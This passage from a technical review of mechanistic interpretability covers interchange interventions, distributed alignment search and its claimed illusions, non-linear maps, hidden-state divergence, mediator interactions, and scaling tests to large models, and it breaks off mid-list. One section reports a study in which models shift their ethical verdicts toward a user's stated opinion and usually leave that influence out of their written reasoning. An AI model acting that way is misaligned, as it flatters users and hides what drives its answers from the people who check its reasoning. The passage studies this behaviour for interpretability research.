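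The high scores apply to averages over many prompts, so they don't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The fitted weights show how much each mechanism contributes, but not why. But the same general pattern occurred in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma-2 2B.

When the researchers also inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional information became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

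People also tend to remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention this only as a parallel. They didn't test people on their lists, so they can't show that people and models make the same errors. Even closely matching errors might have different causes, because a person recalling a list must rely on memory, while a model can still access its hidden vectors for every earlier word. The strictest standard would first require a definition of "the human method." The models partly use the name in the question, as a person might, but they also rely on position and on a pointer that nobody has proposed as a human strategy.

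### When the contents change

The lists above never change, but people often have to keep track of things that do. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and someone then swaps the contents of R and S. A natural hypothesis is that a reader updates a mental picture of the boxes after each sentence, then consults it to answer "sock" when asked what is in Box R.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a picture in CodeLlama-13B. Their texts described seven boxes, then objects being put in, removed or moved between boxes. At the end of the prompt, they used probes to try to read which box each object was in and whether each object was in the box the question asked about.

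For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind of probe was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The second kind was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model therefore seems to collect information about one box once it is clear which box matters. The researchers found no sign of updated contents at the sentences describing each change. They also tested whether the model worked through the changes in order from layer to layer, but the box's earlier states didn't become readable before its final one.

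Probes can miss information that a network stores in an unexpected form, so these failures don't prove that the model has no picture of the boxes. But evidence from swaps also suggests that it doesn't keep an updated one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied the example with R, S and T in four Gemma and Llama models. They tested whether a model updates its picture after the swap or keeps the original contents and applies the swap only when it answers. In the second case, a model asked about Box R would work out that R now stands for the place where S was, then retrieve the sock from there.

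Their results favored the alternative. They traced each piece of information through Gemma-2 9B and found that the identities of the boxes affected the answer via the sentence describing the swap, while the sock affected it directly from its first mention in the text. If the model had built an updated picture, information about the sock should have passed through the new description of Box R.

Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads seemed to determine which part of the input the model attends to. To test this, the researchers took a counterfactual input whose answer came from the first clause and copied only its attention pattern, which records where each head attends, into the model's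 run on the base input. The score for "rabbit", the object in the base input's first clause, rose by 6.79. In a control where the counterfactual input had different objects but the same structure, the score for its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The heads had therefore transferred the position to attend to, but not the object at that position.

Models use peculiar methods for some operations. Tang and colleagues found that models handle an added object much like one in the original description, using the same subspaces to pass on its position. To remove an object from a box, the models mark its name with a tag that suppresses it as an answer. The tag applies everywhere, not just to that box, so it might cause errors if, for example, the object should still be an answer for another box. Tang and colleagues predicted several failures from this mechanism, confirmed them in the models' answers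 and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

These failures help judge the second standard because they give specific errors to look for in people. A reader who updates a mental picture should have no reason to make errors caused by a tag that ignores the boxes. However, neither study reports giving the task to people.

By the strictest standard, both studies are evidence that the models they tested don't keep an updated picture. The result may depend on the texts, which name every object that moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that these names let a model do without a running record, and they note that small models trained on a more abstract task did combine changes step by step across layers.

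The idea that people keep an updated mental picture is only a hypothesis in this setting, which Oh and Demberg take from theories of mental simulation in language comprehension. A person with the text in front of them could also ignore the swaps until the question came, then look back for the relevant ones. A fair comparison would therefore need to control whether people can reread the text, since the models always have access to the earlier text.

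## Can a model pass the test for the wrong reason?

The evidence that Gemma-2 2B stores the position of the right option comes from swaps that changed its answer as predicted. A swap supports the hypothesis only if it worked through the route the model normally uses. The swap might instead open a route that ordinary prompts never use, or the search for the variable might do the computation that the researcher credits to the model. A swap can also mislead because other components compensate for it, or because the dataset can't distinguish two variables.

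### A direction that opens a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that returns the number it receives. For an input x, its hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, so only the third entry carries the input to the output. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

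Suppose the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps along a direction that mixes the first two entries equally. This swap copies the sum of those entries from the counterfactual vector into the base vector, raising it from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each entry.

| What the swap replaces | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
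|---|---|---|
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Mixture of the first and second entries | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixture passes the test because the output is 5, as we would expect if that direction stored the input. But the swap gives 5 only because it turns a difference in the unused first entry into a change in the second entry, which is constant on ordinary inputs.

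Language models can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward part of each layer computes 3,072 numbers and combines them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the sentences about Nick and John. They searched one feed-forward part, which earlier work had found contributes little to this task, and the hidden vector leaving the same layer.

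The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means the two names score the same on average.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in the gap (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its unused portion | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole feed-forward part | −8 | 0.0 |
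| Learned direction in the hidden vector | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its unused portion | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole hidden vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |

(For the hidden vector, "unused" means unused by the three attention heads that copy the name, because later components together read every direction in it.)

In the feed-forward part, most of the effect came from the portion that can't influence the model on its own, and swapping everything had a slight opposite effect. In the hidden vector, removing the unused portion made little difference. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward parts that lie between two components where one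 passes a variable to the other.

### Was it an illusion?

Several developers of DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the check for unused portions would also reject correct explanations. They apply it to the third entry of the tiny network, which does carry the input. Removing the portion that the output weights ignore leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

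That result depends on the length of the direction. Makelov and colleagues define the swap for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling it to length 1, the swap gives the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third entry passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes the illusion. But the misleading mixture also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both candidates reduce to it. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden vector would make the two candidates trade roles.

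The reply is more persuasive about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They add that the gap can shrink by half without changing an answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the position signal, so one that consistently closes half the gap matters. Three such components together, they say, would change the answer.

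A second experiment changed the model's answers more often. Makelov and colleagues found directions in the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the effect disappeared when they removed the unused portion of the direction. However, they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to fit the hypothesis "return the counterfactual input's answer", which is true of any model that answers both questions.

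The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also got an IIA of about 70% in the hidden vector and 4% in the feed-forward part, so requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the misleading direction. The groups disagree about whether the feed-forward part contains real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect. They recommend searching in the hidden vector, since every update at that token position passes through it, and checking how the model writes and reads the direction.

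### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS only rotates the hidden vector before swapping part of it. The formal definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, including one that bends and folds the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

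- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough entries, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows why these assumptions are enough. If 17 + 25 has its own hidden vector, a flexible map can identify the prompt from that vector, compute the carry of 1, and store it in a separate coordinate. The swap replaces this 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47. The map then only needs to return a hidden vector that makes the model print 32, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map is therefore doing the addition, and the model contributes little more than a distinct vector for each prompt.

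Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether training can find one. On the equality puzzle, rotations did much worse in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. Flexible maps removed this difference and scored close to 100% in every layer for two of the three algorithms. They also scored above 80% on an untrained network.

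The name-task experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but a flexible map reached an IIA of about 100% in untrained models of every size. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so in practice the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

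One algorithm for the equality puzzle, which stores the first object, scored near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, because the object seemed to be present in the hidden vector. So with a flexible map, neither a low score nor a high one is enough to establish whether the model uses an algorithm.

The same experiments provide the best argument for rotations. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, even before training, while the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. A high score for a rotation was therefore some evidence of what the model had learned.

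But the restriction is a hypothesis about how models store information, and some models store variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. A high score from a non-linear search for the missing carry in Gemma-2 2B would therefore prove little on its own. It would be more convincing if the same search failed on an untrained copy of the model.

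### Hidden vectors that no prompt produces

The swap in the tiny network produced the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), although every ordinary input gives a vector of the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such states are and when they matter. Suppose a model's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside almost any shape. It also measures a shift away from the ordinary states for three common methods, including a version of DAS.

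The shift is often harmless. Later layers may ignore the part of the hidden vector that changed, or may respond only to whether a number in it is positive. In the second case, changing the number from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs with the rest of the vector.

In a harmful case, the intervention activates part of the network that is normally inactive. The paper's example has two kinds of input, A and B, and three units that each output zero or a positive number. The network chooses A if the outputs add up to more than zero. The intervention adds the average difference between A and B to each B state, which should turn it into an A state.

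| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention changes both B states to A, so it gets a perfect score. But it changes the first through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. Using this unit can also cause side effects that the original test misses. When the researchers added a third answer, C, and a number from the surrounding context, the altered state gave C once that number exceeded 0.75, whereas the ordinary states would give C only above 1.25.

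The paper suggests moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example the effect disappears, which the paper takes as evidence that the abnormal state caused it. But the check is too strict here. The nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A, so the check would also reject the second B state, which became A through an ordinary unit.

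Another remedy is to change how DAS learns its subspace. For each swap, the researcher collects ordinary hidden vectors with the variable values that the altered vector should have, and averages them. An additional loss term then penalizes distance from that average:

$$
L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)
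$$

Here $\hat h$ is the altered hidden vector, $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average (the "counterfactual latent"), and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In a Llama-based model, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. The researchers tried a modified version only on artificial data with ten classes, where it reduced one measure of this distance from 0.032 to 0.007. It also worked better than the usual loss when they applied the learned subspace to classes it had not been trained on.

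The loss term discourages every departure from ordinary states, because the researchers have no reliable way to identify the harmful ones. For some variables, there may also be no ordinary state to use as a target. When a model adds 17 + 25, for example, a hidden vector might store the ones digits 7 and 5 together with the carry. No sum can supply an example with those digits and a carry of 0, since 7 + 5 always carries, so any successful swap of the carry has to create a state that no prompt produces. If the vector stores only the tens digits, the carry and the ones digit of the answer, then 11 + 21 can supply the target, because it differs from 17 + 25 only in the carry.

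### Backups and broken chains

A failed swap can mislead too. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited two problems from the philosophy of causation. He illustrates one with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither mattered.

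If two components of a network each suffice for an answer, both could look irrelevant, because disabling either one alone would leave the answer unchanged. A related case is a backup that acts only when the main component fails. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, but only after disabling the heads they replace. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown two sufficient components acting at once in a large language model, where components more often add to each other's effects and so remain detectable.

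The other problem is that a chain of causes doesn't guarantee that the first affects the last. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, which makes her duck, and ducking saves her life. The boulder did not save her life, because she would have lived without it. Similarly, a researcher can show that A affects B and that B affects the answer without showing that A affects the answer. If A can move B only between 3 and 5, but the answer changes only when B falls below zero, separate tests would show an effect at each link, but changing A would never change the answer.

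Requiring every component to affect the answer creates the opposite problem, because it can leave out steps that explain how the model recognizes a pattern. A published circuit for how Pythia 70M continues a numbered list, such as 1, 2, 3, includes a component that recognizes succession but shows nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what affects that component's activity instead of the answer. He found earlier components, missing from the original circuit, that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

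Mueller recommends testing components by removing their signal when they are active and adding it when they are not. He also suggests using varied datasets and searching over groups of components. Testing every group is impossible in any sizeable model, so researchers have to build groups step by step and may miss some.

### When the effect depends on the rest of the model

Testing in both directions can give different results. The usual swap puts a component's counterfactual state into the base run, and the reverse test puts its base state into the counterfactual run. The table shows a model whose output is 1 if it favors the right answer to the base input and 0 if it doesn't. The output depends on one component and the rest of the model.

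| Component's state from | Everything else from | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Base | 1 | 0 |
| Base | Counterfactual | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0 | 0 |

If either is enough, the usual swap has no effect, because the output stays at 1 in the first two rows. The reverse test has an effect of 1, the difference between the last two rows. If both are needed, these results are the other way round. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two effects the interaction:

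$$
\text{effect in the base run} = \text{effect in the counterfactual run} + \text{interaction}
$$

The interaction is −1 in the "either" column and +1 in the "both" column. It is hard to avoid in a transformer because information can always bypass any single component.

Tests in the base run and the counterfactual run miss different parts of the circuit in GPT-2 small. One of the heads that copy the right name had an effect of 2.58 in the counterfactual run, ranking 1st among the model's 144 heads, but only 0.29 in the base run, ranking 12th. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 in the base run, but only one of them did in the counterfactual run, where the prompt contained three unrelated names and so had no repetition to detect.

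Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit reduced the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 points, while replacing those of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced, so adding the two groups' separate effects would not have predicted the effect of replacing all 144.

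The two rankings agree much more closely when the prompts are similar. Their correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996 for a verb-agreement task in which one word changes from singular to plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the two names traded places and 0.509 when the counterfactual input used three unrelated names. But closely matched prompts can also cause the rankings to miss components. When the names traded places, four heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top 26. Networks with a known algorithm help little in studying this problem, since the interaction was practically zero for 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined.

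The researchers recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to remove it. A large value indicates that a component's apparent importance depends on the prompts and on the rest of the model. A negative value can be a sign of a backup, although three of the four heads the researchers expected to be backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working.

### Two quantities that are always equal

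Even an exact swap can't distinguish two variables that always have the same value. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that are equal in every example. Only one of them causes the output, yet an explanation that names the other as the cause can satisfy the formal definition of a causal abstraction.

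Suppose a network copies its first input and ignores its second, and the dataset contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher believes that the network copies the second input, and finds a place in the network that seems to store it. That place really stores the first input. Replacing its value on (0, 0) with its value on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, as the researcher predicts. More examples with two equal inputs would give the same result. The input (0, 1) would expose the mistake, because the network returns 0 while the hypothesis predicts 1.

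One reply to the post is that every causal explanation depends on the inputs it covers, so this one should be limited to cases where the two inputs are equal. The author agrees that the explanation would then predict the outputs correctly, but denies that it would describe the mechanism. That objection matters most for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs.

Correlations in a language dataset are usually accidental. If every sum with a carry also had an answer above 50, a subspace for "large answer" would look like one for the carry. Adding 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 to the dataset would separate the two, since the first carries but has an answer below 50, and the second has an answer above 50 but doesn't carry. Other quantities necessarily match. A sum carries exactly when the ones digit of its answer is smaller than the ones digit of its first number, as in 17 + 25 = 42, where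 2 is smaller than 7. No dataset could separate these because they are two descriptions of the same variable. A researcher who wants to know how the model computes that variable has to examine earlier steps.

### Which controls catch which mistakes

Swapping the whole feed-forward part of GPT-2 exposed the problem. Comparing the learned direction with a random one would have missed it, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions carries very little of the difference between two prompts. For flexible maps, the more informative comparison is to run the same search on an untrained network.

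Held-out pairs would not have exposed the feed-forward direction either, since it kept its effect with new names and templates. Sutter and colleagues also measured their scores on held-out pairs. A new route through the network can generalize as well as the normal one if the held-out pairs also allow the new route. Held-out pairs are therefore more useful when they also break a correlation or change the format, as the digit-labeled questions did for the position variable.

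To check for side effects, researchers can ask the model about other attributes, as RAVEL does. They can also measure how far the altered hidden vectors are from ordinary ones, look for units that become active only after a swap, and repeat the swap in other contexts. Researchers can't test every context, so a clean result makes a hidden side effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers also need to consider rival explanations when a swap has no effect. For example, the swapped component may be a backup, in which case the same swap should have an effect once researchers disable the main component. In GPT-2 small, disabling the main name-copying heads raised the effect of one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31.

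## How far do these tests reach in large models?

The largest language model in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some studies have used larger models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, found the same mix of mechanisms in models with up to 72 billion parameters. But those models also answered short questions about simple lists, so the research is limited by the simplicity of the tasks as well as the size of the models.

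### What the restrictions hide

Answers in MIB are at most a few tokens long, such as a letter, a name or a number. IIA depends on this because it compares the model's output with one expected answer. A request to summarize a report has many good answers, so nobody can say exactly which text a swap should produce. Tests with short answers also miss mistakes that build up as a model writes. Even with two-digit sums, the carry swap in Gemma-2 2B did much worse when the model had to write out the answer than when researchers only compared how strongly it favored each of two sums.

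The causal-variable tests also drop any pair in which the model gets either answer wrong, which removes more pairs as the task gets harder. If errors are independent, 81% of randomly formed pairs remain for a model that is right 90% of the time. At 65% accuracy, which is Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on addition, 42% remain, and at 30% only 9% do. The remaining pairs tend to be the easier ones, so testing a model on a benchmark of difficult problems would show only how it solves the few that are easy for it. Using the model's own answers as targets avoids the filter, even where no algorithm can be written, but then the model can't be compared with a proposed method.

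The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open contest that Arad and colleagues describe, improved the search methods within these limits. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The gains came from combining methods and from regularization, which discourages a search from fitting noise. Only one team entered the part of the contest on finding causal variables. Better scores on the benchmark's models and tasks make the searches more useful, but aren't evidence that the searches work on larger models or longer answers.

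Access to a model's internals is a separate limit. An interchange intervention needs the model's hidden vectors, but a company that offers a model only through an online service normally returns just its text. Outsiders can score such a model on "what if" questions or altered-rule tasks, but they can't swap its internal state. For this reason, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) could study only models with published weights in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They chose seven models, partly based on what would fit on a single graphics processor, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Their most detailed analysis covered one 20-billion-parameter model and took over 3,000 hours of processor time.

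### An early attempt with Alpaca

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues made one of the first attempts to scale up distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

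Alpaca's prompt contained a price range, an amount, and an instruction to say "yes" only if the amount was in the range. The proposed algorithm has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the amount is at least the lower limit and one for whether it is at most the upper limit. For example, the base input could be $2.50 with a range of $2 to $3, and the counterfactual input could be $4 with a range of $5 to $6.

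| What the swap moves | Its value in the counterfactual input | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | – | yes |
| Whether the amount reaches the lower limit | false | no |
| Whether the amount stays within the upper limit | true | yes |
| The finished answer | no | no |

This pair can't distinguish the lower-limit variable from the finished answer. If the amount were $7 instead of $4, it would reach the lower limit but exceed the upper one. Moving the lower-limit variable would then leave the answer at "yes", while moving the finished answer would still change it to "no".

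Wu, Geiger and colleagues concluded that Alpaca uses the two variables. Alternative algorithms, such as one that measures how far the amount is from the middle of the range, fitted less well. The learned subspaces also kept working when the researchers changed the price ranges and added irrelevant instructions. This was good evidence that DAS could work in a general-purpose model. But the task has a one-word answer and a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and later work in larger models has mostly used similar tasks.

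### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates interchange interventions. A model adding 17 and 25 might write that 7 + 5 is 12, write "carry 1", and then add the tens. For 30 + 47, it may not mention carrying. The two responses differ in length and wording, so the fortieth token may be a digit in one and a comma in the other, and the researcher no longer knows which hidden vectors correspond. Models also usually choose each word partly at random, so two responses to the same prompt can differ, and a difference after a swap may have nothing to do with the swap.

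The written text is also part of the computation. Once the model has written "carry 1", it can read that 1 at every later step. If a researcher swaps the carry in a hidden vector after that point, the written 1 stays in place, so the answer may remain 42 even if the model uses the carry. An earlier swap might make the model write "carry 0" and answer 32, but the model might have worked out the rest from the text alone. To test whether the model relies on the written carry, a researcher can change it to 0 in the text and let the model continue.

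*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested models that write out their addition by swapping in hidden vectors from a problem with the opposite carry. The swap favored the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. It left all the other digits unchanged in 92.2% of cases, so a general breakdown of the model doesn't explain the failure. On 15 other pairs, the researchers kept the written text fixed and measured only the model's probabilities. The swap made the predicted digit more likely, but had a smaller effect on the complete answer. The experiment was exploratory and can't show whether the carry was stored elsewhere or the model was reading it from the text.

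### Holding the response fixed

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of diverging responses by giving the model the same response after two different prompts. The paper studies how a user's opinion influences a model's judgment of an ethical dilemma. One prompt gives someone's account of a situation and asks whether that person is in the wrong. The other adds a sentence in which the user says they think the person is in the wrong.

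The sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models often didn't mention it. In 500 responses from each model, Im and colleagues found explicit references to the user's suggestion in at least 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's. Reading the written reasoning would therefore often miss the influence. Their test works as follows:

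1. Generate a response to each prompt.
2. Take one of these responses and run the model on it twice, once after each prompt. At every token, record the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.
3. In one run, replace the hidden vectors at selected tokens with those from the other run.
4. Check how much closer the probabilities move to those of the other run.

Because the response is identical in both runs, each of its tokens has an exact counterpart. The test also doesn't require a high-level causal model, since the target is what the model itself predicts after the other prompt. Im and colleagues measure the result as

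$$
\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L}{D}
$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the two runs' probabilities before the swap, and $L$ is the divergence that remains afterwards. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If it falls from 0.50 to 0.42, the recovery is 16%.

Im and colleagues chose which tokens to swap in two steps. They first trained a small network to edit the hidden vectors at one layer so that the model's probabilities after one prompt matched those after the other. They then measured which edits mattered most. Many of the most important ones were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, or in the wording of the question, and few were at words central to the argument.

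They tested these locations by swapping the model's own hidden vectors. Swapping the filler tokens and the question together recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. The filler tokens mattered more in Gemma, and the question mattered more in DeepSeek. The selected tokens recovered between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much as the same number of random tokens. The locations therefore carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than four-fifths of the effect remained. This may be because the swap affected only one layer and left the prompt unchanged, so later layers could still get information about the suggestion from other tokens.

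Copying hidden vectors closely also didn't guarantee copying behavior. When Im and colleagues trained their editing network to reproduce the other run's hidden vectors, it recovered 20.4% of the effect in DeepSeek, compared with 47.8% when they trained it to reproduce the probabilities. In Gemma, the version that matched the vectors left the probabilities further from the target than they were without an edit.

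Fixing the response also removes part of what a researcher may want to explain. Suppose the suggestion makes a model describe the author as "suspicious" early on, and that word leads it to a harsher verdict. With the response fixed, the word appears in both runs, so the test can detect that the suggestion made "suspicious" more likely, but not the word's effect on the verdict. The recovery figures measure the suggestion's influence on each next word given the same preceding text, not how much of the change in the final verdict the selected tokens explain. Im and colleagues also studied only one kind of suggestion on one dataset.

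### No predicted answers in 384 swaps

An interchange intervention can fail even when the problem is short and the model doesn't write out its reasoning. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The model had to count objects in a picture and then work out the count after two changes, such as adding two cabinets and then three more.

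The model correctly reported the initial count in 100 of 160 cases but gave the wrong final count in 50 of those 100. When the prompt stated the initial count, it got all 50 right. It also solved every problem in a text-only version that stated the initial count and the two changes. Zhang and Lu used text-only prompts to test whether the model computes the count after the first change and then applies the second change to it.

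In their example, the base input reaches 2 after the first change, and the second change adds 3, so it ends at 5. The counterfactual input reaches 12 after the first change and ends at 11.

| What the swap moves | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 5 |
| The count after the first change | 15 |
| The finished answer | 11 |

The experiment used 16 pairs and swapped one token's whole hidden vector at a time, trying eight layers and three token positions for each pair. None of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, though 13 changed the model's answer. The swaps slightly lowered the average probability of the right answer to the base input but had no clear effect on the probability of the predicted answer.

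The 384 swaps aren't 384 independent tests, since each pair occurs 24 times. The 48 swaps in the model's last layer, one of the eight tested, couldn't have changed the answer. All three positions came before the final instructions about the answer's format, and there was no later layer through which a change at those positions could affect the answer.

The other swaps are more informative, but their results have several possible explanations. The model may spread the intermediate count over several tokens, so replacing one vector would leave the rest in place. Or it may never compute that count. If a problem starts with 1, adds 2 and then adds 3, a solver can add 2 and 3 first, then add the resulting 5 to 1. The model was able to state the intermediate count when the question described it clearly, but that doesn't show that it uses this count when asked only for the final one. Zhang and Lu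 draw conclusions only about the single-token swaps they tried.

They also tried to repair the errors on pictures. Stating the initial count in the prompt had fixed all 50, so they copied a hidden vector from a run with that statement into a run without it. They chose two promising locations on one set of pictures and tested them on another. Copying the vector at either location fixed none of the 17 errors, so it wasn't enough to pass on the information from the prompt.

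### Editing a word's role

McCoy and colleagues had more success with a different kind of intervention. They start from a formula for what a hidden vector contains, based on the idea that a model stores each word together with its role. Adding up vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total for "dogs chase cats", so the words alone aren't enough. The formula is

$$
E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b
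$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word, and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as "subject". The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. For example, a word vector (2, 1) and a role vector (1, 3) give the four products 2, 6, 1 and 3. The sum adds these products for all the words, and $W$ and $b$ convert the total into a vector like the model's own.

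McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They then replaced the model's vectors for the problem at every layer with the formula's output. If the formula had left out something the model needed, the answers should have gotten worse. They report that the formula fit the model's representations well and that the model's behavior stayed largely the same after the replacement.

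The formula also predicts how to edit an internal state. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", "clever" describes the subject. To make it describe the object, the researcher subtracts the part of the vector for "clever" in its old role and adds the part for "clever" in its new one:

$$
E_{\text{new}} = E - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}})
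$$

McCoy and colleagues report that after such an edit, the network behaves as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit changes one relation and leaves the words unchanged, so it is more specific than swapping a whole hidden vector. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers can find and change structured information in models larger than those in MIB.

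But the formula describes how a model represents its input, which isn't enough to establish what algorithm the model uses. For the problem 7 + −6 × 3, the formula contains the three numbers and their positions but has no separate term for the product, −18. Its fit therefore doesn't show whether GPT-OSS computes that product before adding 7. An interchange intervention on the product would test this. A formula can also contain more information than the model does. For example, a formula that records each word's position from both ends of a list would fit a model that records only the position from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to show that such structure exists, and they don't claim to have found its simplest version.

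### Counterfactual prompts for unplanned behavior

All these experiments begin with a task that a researcher chose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, begin with whatever a model happens to do. Their system, which they developed in a research program at Anthropic, is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

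1. Run the model 30 times on each of a set of prompts.
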